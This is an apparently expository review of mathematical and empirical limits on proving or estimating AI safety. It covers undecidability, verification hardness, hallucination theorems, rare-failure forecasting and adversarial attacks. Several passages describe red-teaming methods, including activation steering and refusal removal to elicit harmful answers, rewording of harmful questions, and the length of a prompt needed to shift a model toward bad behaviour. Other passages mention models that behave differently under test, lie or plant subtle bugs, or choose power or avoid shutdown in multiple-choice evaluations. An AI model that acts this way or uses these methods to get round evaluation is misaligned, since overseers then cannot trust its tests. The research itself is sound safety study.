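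Agarwal says any two of the three properties can be achieved together. Exact solvers are sound and complete for suitable specifications of bounded networks, but can take exponential time. Bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each neuron's output layer by layer, is sound and fast for a chosen region of inputs. Statistical tests are fast and can make the chance of certifying a bad system small, but not zero.

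To illustrate the gap, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Bound propagation certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region but failed on those covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal presents the failure as the gap that the theorem predicts, but it reflects how loose bound propagation's bounds are, since an exact method could easily check this network. The 32 neurons divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner.

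### Choosing a program that people can prove safe

The main reply to the undecidability theorems is that developers don't need a procedure that can decide whether any given program is safe. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) stress that the theorems concern arbitrary AI systems. They propose starting from components already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety, so that every resulting system has a proof of safety. This can produce infinitely many safe systems without anyone having to determine whether other systems are safe.

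People have verified useful software. In 2009 the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, completed a computer-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires. No algorithm could have produced such a proof for every possible kernel, but the developers needed one only for seL4, which they had designed with the proof in mind.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, an example that also supports this reply. A busy beaver is a program that writes at least as many symbols as any other halting program of its size. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In a 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 machines with five internal states probably ran forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, which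 confirmed that the existing record-holder, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, is a busy beaver. With six states, the remaining cases include machines that resemble the unsolved Collatz problem in number theory. An undecidable problem can thus have many solvable cases, although the difficulty may rise very quickly with size.

A computer that can run any program is still easy to predict when the program it runs is a pocket calculator. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* overlooks this when it uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably.

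Melo and colleagues also recommend building AI systems that always halt. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, and if its input has *L* bits, it could in principle be tested on all 2^*L* inputs. For a black-and-white picture 28 pixels square, that is about 10^236 inputs, too many to test. The researchers suggest filtering the outputs instead. A judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a fixed, approved response, so the whole system meets the judge's standard even if nobody understands the network. The researchers acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a judge that recognises harm. The method also requires a response that is safe in every situation, and a machine that controls a moving vehicle may not have one.

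The guarantee can disappear when a program runs a language model repeatedly as an agent, because nothing limits the number of rounds. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop. However, halting alone does not make misbehavior decidable. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run another program T for *n* steps, and misbehave if T has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves requires deciding whether T halts. Fixed limits on both running time and input size restore decidability. Melo and colleagues add that a system can still be misaligned even if its alignment is decidable.

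### Why large networks are different

The seL4 developers wrote every line of their kernel and knew what each part was for. Training sets the billions of numbers in a large neural network, and nobody has a specification for each part from which to build a proof. Often the network as a whole has no formal specification either. A kernel's rules about which program may use which memory are easy to state precisely, but nobody has precisely defined when a chatbot's advice is manipulative.

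Even with a precise specification, exact verification can require a great deal of computation. Agarwal cites a 2017 proof that checking simple linear properties is NP-complete for ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, and the network with 529 pieces was easy to verify only because it was tiny.

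A developer could choose a smaller or more orderly system, but people use large networks because nobody knows how to write equally capable programs that are easy to verify. Verifying the software around a network is more realistic. If a kernel is proved to prevent an agent from writing outside one folder, the agent cannot do so whatever its weights are. The proof covers only actions that the kernel can recognise, so the agent can still lie persuasively to its user or put a subtle bug in a file it is allowed to edit.

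### Hard in the worst case

3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a formula made of three-part clauses, is NP-complete. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but no known method quickly finds a satisfying one for every formula that has one. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is faster on the hardest formulas, but according to Aaronson its running time still grows almost exponentially. Verifying a network exactly is at least as hard as 3-SAT, because someone can build a network that misbehaves if and only if its input satisfies a chosen formula. Unless all NP problems have fast solutions, every exact verification method is therefore slow on some networks, but this does not show that a particular network is one of them. Despite the worst-case hardness of satisfiability, solvers routinely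 settle formulas from industry with many thousands of variables.

*The Alignment Trap* claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete even when people tolerate some errors. Its proof requires the tolerated share of failures to be smaller than one input out of 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of input bits. A single failing input would exceed that share, so the proof covers only the case where no failures are allowed. The paper defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI with the wrong goals would search for edge cases. That is a good reason not to dismiss rare failures, but it does not show that every system is hard to verify.

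### Estimating instead of proving

When an exact answer costs too much, an estimate may be enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains this with a formula of three clauses and five variables, all of which must hold:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

Each variable is true or false, so there are 32 assignments. A clause fails only when all three of its parts are false.

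| Clause | Fails only when | Failing assignments |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or not x₃ or x₄ | x₁ false, x₃ true, x₄ false | 4 |
| not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅ | x₂ true, x₃ false, x₅ true | 4 |
| x₂ or not x₄ or x₅ | x₂ false, x₄ true, x₅ false | 4 |

No assignment falsifies two clauses, because that would require opposite values for some variable. So 12 of the 32 assignments falsify the formula and 20 satisfy it, which is a satisfying share of 0.625.

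Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of the share without counting. Each clause holds for 7/8 of assignments, so the estimate is (7/8)³, or about 0.67. This is slightly too high because independence implies that some assignments violate more than one clause, and here none do. With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 assignments to count, but multiplying the clauses' probabilities would still take almost no time.

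The same method can go badly wrong. Suppose 20 clauses all contain x₁, never negated, and otherwise share no variables. Assuming independence gives (7/8)^20, or about 7 per cent. But setting x₁ to true satisfies every clause, so the correct answer is just over 50 per cent. The Alignment Research Center describes refinements that account for such patterns. One makes a separate estimate for each possible number of true variables and then averages the estimates. For the three-clause formula this also gives 0.67, because the formula has almost as many negated variables as plain ones. This refinement would help more with a formula that had far more of one than the other.

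Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call independence a default assumption that people should revise when they notice a connection. Mathematicians use it to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2, and correcting for known connections raises the simplest estimate by about 30 per cent. The same assumption predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Someone who relied on the assumption and missed that fact would be completely confident in the wrong answer.

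Selection is a more serious problem for AI. Multiplying the clauses' probabilities gives exactly the right average over randomly chosen formulas, but it may be far off for a formula that someone chose because it has many solutions. In the toy model with the hashed secret, a failing input certainly exists if the builder stored the hash of a real string, but the chance that one exists is only about 2^−128 if the builder stored random bits. Only information about how the builder chose the bits can distinguish the two cases.

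Training also selects networks, so treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of how often it does harm. The Alignment Research Center hopes to start from the random case and then update the estimate with all the information that training used. No known method does this in general. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a sensible estimator should have, and know of no estimator that has all six. They also warn that valid arguments can make an estimate worse, and that someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator. In *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a former intern at the center praises much of its research but rejects the underlying agenda, and accuses the center of a motte-and-bailey fallacy, which means advertising an ambitious claim and defending a more modest one.

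### Do safe policies have measure zero?

*The Alignment Trap* also argues that training cannot find a safe AI because safe ones are too rare. It treats each setting of a network's parameters as a policy and claims that the robustly safe policies have measure zero. Measure here means volume in parameter space, not the share of inputs that fail. A line, for example, has measure zero in a plane because it has no area.

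The claim is false for very simple networks. One example is a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and one neuron, which outputs *wx* + *b* when that is positive and 0 otherwise. An output above 1 counts as unsafe. If *w* and *b* both lie between −0.4 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.8, and a small change to the input cannot make it unsafe. These values of *w* and *b* fill a square of area 0.64.

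The error in the proof is the assumption that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always make a safe policy unsafe. That may be true of a policy that only just meets the standard. But the proof also contains the correct claim that the safety margin varies continuously with the parameters. If a policy has margin to spare, all sufficiently small changes therefore leave it safe, so a small ball of safe policies, which has positive volume, surrounds it.

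The paper's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1 per cent. The paper presents this as support, but random sampling would almost certainly find no members of a measure-zero set. Another theorem is supposed to extend the result from perfect safety to systems with a small error, but its proof wrongly treats the policies that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one.

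Some safety standards do define sets of measure zero. If *w* + *b* had to equal exactly 0.5, the safe settings would form a line. But most safety rules forbid some outputs and allow many others. The paper's count of Boolean functions has the same flaw, because it assumes that only one function is safe. With four input bits, that is one function in 65,536. If each of the 16 possible inputs had four possible answers, three of them harmless, about 1 per cent of functions would be safe. That share would still shrink as the number of inputs grew, so safe behaviour could be very rare among random functions without having measure zero.

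*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), a companion to Yao's *The Alignment Trap*, starts from the fact that some families of networks can approximate any continuous function, including catastrophic ones. It concludes that every useful member of such a family must have catastrophic failures. This does not follow, because a trained network computes only one function, and that function need not have catastrophic failures.

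Even if safe policies did have measure zero, training might still reach them. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss, the score that training tries to minimise. If the loss is (*w* + *b* − 0.5)², the best settings of *w* and *b* form a line, which has zero area. With a small enough step, gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to that line from every starting point, though it may never land exactly on it.

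*The Alignment Trap* reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming most of it. One of its axioms is, roughly, that the safe set has at least two fewer dimensions than the parameter space, which is a stronger condition than having measure zero. Another is that typical training paths avoid sets that thin. This is reasonable for paths unrelated to the set, but a loss can steer a path towards it. The paper also estimates that finding a safe policy by random sampling would take about 2^1,000,000 tries for a network with a million parameters. But training routinely finds networks that write good English, even though random sampling would be hopeless for that too.

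Whether training finds safe policies therefore depends on which way the loss pushes. The paper claims that improving capability generally works against safety. This would be important if true, but the paper supports it only with a short verbal argument. A large volume of safe policies does not guarantee success either. If the loss gives an honest model and an evaluation simulator the same score, it does not push training towards honesty, even if honest models fill half of the parameter space.

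## How often failing inputs occur

No algorithm can check every program for safety, but a developer may only need to know how often one particular model fails. That is a question about measure, the weighted share of inputs that fail. People often answer it with a proof that failing inputs exist, as in the debate over whether language models must hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods). Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that for any language model, some choice of correct answers makes it wrong on infinitely many questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this and prove a compatible result, that a suitable learner can make the probability of such errors as low as desired.

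### A world built to contradict the model

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that always halts and returns an answer to any question. They define the truth as a function that assigns exactly one correct answer to each question, and they say a model hallucinates when it gives a different one. Their proof uses the same method as Turing's proof about the halting problem.

1. List all the models under consideration, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
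2. List all possible questions.
3. Let the correct answer to the first question be anything except the first model's answer, let the correct answer to the second be anything except the second model's, and so on.
4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. If the correct answer to question *i* differs from the answers of all the first *i* models, the tenth model, for example, is wrong about the tenth question and every question after it.

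The proof constructs a truth that contradicts the models. If the first question asks for the capital of France and the first model answers "Paris", the proof defines the correct answer as something else. One rule the paper suggests is to take the next string in the list of all strings, which could be "Parit". So for every list of models there is some truth that they all get wrong, but that truth need not match the facts of the real world. Xu and colleagues argue that real models must hallucinate too, because their formal world is part of the real world. This does not follow from the construction, since a model could be right about everything anyone asks and still disagree with an invented truth.

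A better argument uses a ground truth that wasn't constructed for the proof. No program can decide, for every pair of statements in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other. A model that answers every such question with yes or no must therefore get infinitely many wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, a programmer could patch it with a list of corrections, and the result would be a program that decides every case. Suzuki and colleagues strengthen the original theorem by constructing a single ground truth that no program can compute and on which every language model fails infinitely often. These results don't show how often people ask the questions that models get wrong.

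Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can use language models automatically for any safety-critical decision without external aids such as databases, guardrails or human control. Their theorem applies only if the supply of questions is unlimited. If a model only has to sort a thousand possible sensor readings into "safe" and "unsafe", it can sort them all correctly, and someone can check that it does.

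### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

A model can fail on infinitely many questions that together hardly ever come up. Similarly, if you toss a coin until it lands tails, the number of heads can be 30 or any of the infinitely many larger numbers, but the probability of getting 30 or more is about one in a billion.

To show that a learner can achieve this, Suzuki and colleagues use a very simple one, the "rote memorizer". It stores every question in its training data with the answer given there, and returns a blank for any other question. Since very long questions are rare, we can choose a length that questions almost never exceed, and only finitely many questions are shorter than that. With enough training data, the data will include all of these except some that are collectively very unlikely to be asked. The learner's error rate can therefore be made as small as we like,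 whatever the truth is and whatever language people speak.

Suppose that questions are written with 27 characters, the letters and a space, and that just under half a per cent of questions are longer than 20 characters. The formula from Suzuki and colleagues then gives about 10^34 as the number of training examples needed to guarantee an error rate below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. A cleverer learner would not help much in the worst case. They use a no-free-lunch theorem to show that any learner that has seen at most half as many examples as there are possible questions will, for some possible set of correct answers, get about half of its answers wrong. Real models do better by making assumptions about language and the world, and Suzuki and colleagues stress that their figures are not an estimate of what such models need.

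Their result is therefore another existence result. It shows that a suitable combination of data and learner exists, and they add that this holds whether or not anyone could realistically prepare it. That is enough to support their main point, that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people see in practice, but it gives no reason to expect a low error rate from any model a company could build.

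The proof also assumes that every answer in the training data is acceptable, and that the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions the model receives in use. Suzuki and colleagues say they could relax the first assumption to require only that the most frequent answer to each question be acceptable. The second assumption is harder to relax. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that errors can be called "statistically negligible" only if the training data represent the environment in which people will use the model.

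### Saying "I don't know"

Suzuki and colleagues in general have to count a blank from the rote memorizer as an error, though most users would prefer a blank to a confident falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that never hallucinates is easy to build. Such a model looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know".

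This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, but the two papers define hallucination differently, and a failure rate means little without a definition of failure. Xu and colleagues' formal definition counts "I don't know" as wrong whenever the correct answer is something else, although they grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. By their definition, the calculator would also hallucinate in some formal world, namely one where 3 + 8 is not 11. An earlier theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala used another definition. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact in that theorem is anything the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

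Kalai and colleagues prove that some models must hallucinate, and unlike the diagonal argument, their theorem gives a rate. It concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text. The rate applies to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, then about a fifth of future questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model tends to be calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, so it gives dates about as often as the text does. For those people it can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

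The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which matter when there are few training examples. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is about 18 per cent for 100 million examples and under 8 per cent for a million. For 10,000 examples the minimum is below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a model knows the answers to 900 of 1,000 questions and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. It would get about 920 right and 80 wrong by guessing, compared with 900 right and none wrong by abstaining. Guessing therefore earns a higher score on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks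 that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way.

They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to gain from answering only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is nine points. (For 75 per cent the paper gives a penalty of two points, but its formula gives three.)

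The argument describes an ideal test-taker, and how much the penalties would change real models would have to be tested. The argument does fit one of the paper's examples. When prompted to give Kalai's birthday only if it was known, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. An instruction in the prompt may do little to prevent guessing that training has rewarded. Some other errors are not caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably.

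### A small rate times a large number

Suppose better data and grading reduce a model's failure rate to one query in ten million. It will still fail about 100 times in a billion queries. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, which could range from getting someone's birthday wrong to giving working instructions for a weapon.

Testers also have trouble establishing that a rate is so low. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *m* independent queries is (1 − *p*)^*m*, or roughly e^(−*mp*), which falls to 5 per cent when *mp* is about 3. A test with no failures therefore rules out rates above about 3/*m* with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the rate were 3/*m* or higher, at least 95 in 100 such tests would find a failure.

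| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, so a test with no failures is compatible with a very large number of failures in use. The last row requires more tests than the billion queries they are meant to protect. If the real failure rate were one in a billion, those billion queries would produce at least one failure with probability 63 per cent, and sometimes several.

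The rule also assumes that the testers recognise every failure, and the bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. For example, if the toy model passes every test on random strings, that gives no bound on its failure rate once people can read its secret string on a leaflet.

### Near misses

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how likely each query is to fail. Most chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and harmful instructions once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. By measuring it, testers can see which passing queries came closest to failing and estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

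They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. It implies that if one query in *n* scores above ψ, then for large *n*

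ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger values of *n*.

Some invented figures illustrate how quickly the risk can grow. A test with 1,000 queries could measure the first two rows, and the other two are predictions from the line.

| Size of the group of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
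|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each time the group becomes ten times larger, the failure rate of its worst query loses half its zeros, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example. The tester has probably never seen a failure, but the forecast is that one of 100,000 users will send a query that fails 1 time in 10.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, with up to 100,000 automatically written queries for each. To save computation, they usually measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases.

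Across all the sizes tested, 72 per cent of the forecasts missed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they may lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

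In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. These forecasts were much closer, with an average error of roughly a factor of 1.5, but they covered at most 10,000 queries. The researchers also varied the instructions that tell a model its job, and forecast how often it would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were fairly accurate, but the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently without a list of options.

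Many small risks can also add up, even when no single query is especially risky. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99 per cent. This is why Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that pre-release evaluations are much less useful when one failure could be catastrophic.

The forecasts make more use of each query than the 3/*m* rule, but they lose its guarantee. If 900 independent tests produce no failures, the rule limits the failure rate to about one in 300, whatever the pattern of risk. The forecast for 90,000 queries is right only if the pattern among the ten riskiest test queries continues. The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues checked covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas popular chatbots receive billions of queries. They think the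 line would extend that far, but nobody has checked.

### Rare answers to a single question

To use near misses, testers must first measure very small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by repeatedly asking five small open models the same 313 harmful questions, without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the questions. When the model gave 10,000 random answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

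Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate these numbers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of questions would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. At that error rate, Olmo should also have scored about 63 per cent. Unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's refusals much more often than Olmo's, such errors can explain only a small part of Llama's result.

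Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They then sample from this version and correct for the difference. Suppose that a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 in the real model and one in ten in the unsafe version. Five hundred answers from the real model would probably include no harmful ones, while 500 from the unsafe version would include about 50. Each of those 50 counts as a thousandth of an answer, because the real model is a thousand times less likely to give it. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the real model's probability.

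In the experiments, the method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works best when the unsafe version misbehaves in the same ways as the real model. If the real model has a rare kind of failure that the unsafe version hardly ever shows, a sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. It also requires white-box access, so outsiders cannot use it if the developer keeps the weights private.

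Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026), also use intermediate models. They blend the scores that two models give each possible next word. One is the small model Qwen 3 4B, and the other is a version of it altered to remove its tendency to refuse. As the original's share of the blend rises, the blended model complies with harmful requests less often. Once the compliance rate is below one half, its logarithm falls roughly along a straight line. If the model complies 10 per cent of the time when the original's share is 50 per cent, 1 per cent at 60 per cent and 0.1 per cent at 70 per cent, extending the line gives a rate of one in a million for the original.

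Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and did better than importance sampling. The score measures how well a method separates the requests the model would comply with from the rest, not whether the predicted rates are accurate. The comparison used a plain version of importance sampling, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to bring the unsafe model closer to the real one. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed regularity and may not hold elsewhere.

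### From tests to use

An accurate estimate for one query may be a poor guide to a reworded version of it. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Phi-4 had a less than one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19 per cent chance for the riskiest rewording. That is the highest figure among 25 rewordings, but a popular model will receive far more than 25 versions of a common question.

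They then put 30 per cent of the reworded questions in a test set and used it to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70 per cent. The predictions were accurate, but because the split was random, both sets will have contained rewordings of the same original questions. In practice, users also ask about things no tester thought of.

All these methods of forecasting from a test assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that attackers do not adapt their queries to the model. The queries can change even without an attacker. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in a tenth of its answers about one obscure drug, and one query in a million is about that drug. The failure rate is then 100 in a billion queries. If a news story makes queries about the drug a thousand times more common, the same model will fail 100,000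 times in a billion. An attacker who knows about the weakness can ask only about that drug. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can also be safe in every test and fail often in use.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts using real queries after release. This would catch a gradual change in what people ask, as long as the riskiest queries get riskier before one of them causes harm. It would also let the developer keep estimating how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk. For a failure that must never happen even once, the developer has to get the warning from near misses.

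## How hard failing inputs are to find

Someone deliberately looking for a failure cares about how hard it is to find, not how rarely ordinary users would run into it. Theorems about this difficulty address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a robust model exists, whether training can find it, and whether an attacker can find an input that makes the trained model fail. A well-known theorem about language models concerns how long a failing prompt has to be, rather than how hard it is to find. Testers have recently begun to measure the search itself in hours and dollars.

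### When training cannot find the robust model

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier had adversarial examples: (1) no robust classifier exists, (2) one exists but finding it takes too much data, (3) finding it takes a reasonable amount of data but too much computation, or (4) researchers had not yet found the right algorithm. The geometric theorem of Shafahi and colleagues concerns the first reason. Bubeck and colleagues doubt that this reason applies to photographs, because people recognise them robustly. They also give evidence against the second reason and show that the third is possible.

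If the robust classifier is one of a known list of candidates, a learner can try each candidate on attacked versions of the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples she needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2^1,000 candidates, she needs a number of examples roughly proportional to 1,000, which may be feasible to collect, but trying the candidates one at a time takes 2^1,000 rounds.

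A cleverer method might avoid trying every possibility, so Bubeck and colleagues construct a task on which a large class of methods cannot. The data look like random noise in all but a few hidden directions. The two classes lie far apart along those directions, so a classifier that used them would withstand large changes to its input. But the directions are hard to find, because many of the usual statistics of each class match those of pure noise. Training quickly finds a simple linear rule that also separates the classes, but this rule relies on a signal so faint that a small change to the input can reverse it.

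The theorem covers every algorithm that learns from statistical queries, which are requests for an average over the whole population, answered with a small error. Gradient descent and most other standard methods work this way. On this task, these algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier, even if the answers are extremely precise. Because the theorem covers only these algorithms, it needs no unproved assumption about computational hardness. It does not cover methods such as nearest neighbour, which labels a new case by its resemblance to stored examples, although the researchers expect those to fail here too.

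Nobody has shown that classifying photographs resembles this task. Robust accuracy on small photographs has also risen substantially since 2018, so it was low then at least partly because researchers had not yet found better methods.

### When an attacker can find the failing input

In the example from Diochnos and colleagues, about half of all 10,000-bit strings lay within 117 bit changes of an error. An attacker still has to work out which bits to change, and there are about 10^275 ways to choose 117 positions. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) prove in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that the attacker can find the right bits in polynomial time.

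The theorem applies to inputs whose *n* parts are independent of one another (a product distribution). It measures distance by the number of parts changed and assumes that the classifier already errs on some fixed share of inputs. The attacker goes through the input one part at a time, repeatedly filling in the remaining parts at random to estimate how likely an error is, and changes a part only if that raises the likelihood enough. A number of changes proportional to √*n* is enough to make an error almost certain. The attacker needs black-box access to the classifier, a supply of typical inputs and a way to get the right answers. The same method works on training data. An attacker who replaces about √*m* of *m* training examples with other correctly labelled ones can make a bad outcome almost certain if it already happens some of the time without an attack.

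The attacker learns about errors by sampling, so errors must be common enough to appear in a sample. The theorem's bound on the number of changes is small relative to *n* only if the error rate is well above log *n*/√*n*, which is roughly 1.4 per cent for a million parts. The toy model with one secret string shows why a condition like this is necessary. Its inputs are random bits, so they form a product distribution, but its error rate is 2^−128 and a black-box search for the string is hopeless.

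### When an attacker cannot

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task on which adversarial examples exist but no feasible attack finds them. The construction uses digital signatures, which are short codes that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce in a reasonable time.

1. Take any classifier that has adversarial examples.
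2. Change the task so that every input arrives with a signature of its contents.
3. Let the new classifier refuse any input whose signature is invalid, and treat the rest as the old classifier did.

If an attacker alters the picture, the old signature no longer matches, and forging a new one takes far too long. Adversarial examples still exist, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one worked.

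The classifier also has to know which public key to use. In the full construction, every input carries its own key, written in an error-correcting code that spreads it over so much of the input that replacing it takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make. But someone who can write the whole input can create her own pair of keys and sign whatever she likes, including a picture that the classifier gets wrong. The construction therefore makes failing inputs hard to find only when they must be close to a given input, and other failing inputs are no harder to make than before. It would not protect a chatbot, because users write their own prompts.

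Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack does not work here because it needs the parts of an input to be independent, and a signature depends on the rest of the input. Garg and colleagues also give a version in which the classifier must always choose one of two labels. Feasible attackers almost never make it err, while an attacker with unlimited time can make it err about half the time. These results assume that secure signatures exist. Garg and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, because whenever typical inputs are easy to generate and feasible attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, one can also generate logic formulas that have solutions nobody can find efficiently.

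They describe their result as evidence that we live in the better of two possible worlds, the one where hardness can help the defender. The result shows that this can happen, but they write that it is an open question whether it happens for photographs.

### How long a failing prompt has to be

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study attackers who write the whole prompt. They score every sentence from −1 to 1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and define a model's score as the average over the sentences it might produce next. They then treat the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of two components:

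P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, whose score never exceeds some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. P₊ is the well-behaved component, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt.

This is like an editor secretly picking one of two writers, one of them rude, to write an entire text. Each rude sentence makes a reader more confident that the editor picked the rude writer. A prompt shifts the weights of the two components in the same way, by Bayes' rule.

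The odds of the bad component rise faster when the components are easier to tell apart. Wolf and colleagues call the components β-distinguishable if, however long the text already is, the log-likelihood of a further sentence drawn from the bad component is on average more than β higher under the bad component than under the good one. Each such sentence then typically multiplies the odds of the bad component by at least e^β, which is about 148 if β is 5. At that rate, a bad component that starts with a weight of one in a million has odds of about three to one in its favour after three sentences and nearly 500 to one after four.

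The theorem states that there is a prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's score below γ + ε, almost as low as that of the bad component. The table gives this length for ε = 0.1, rounded up to whole sentences.

| Weight of the bad component | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 18 | 4 | 1 |
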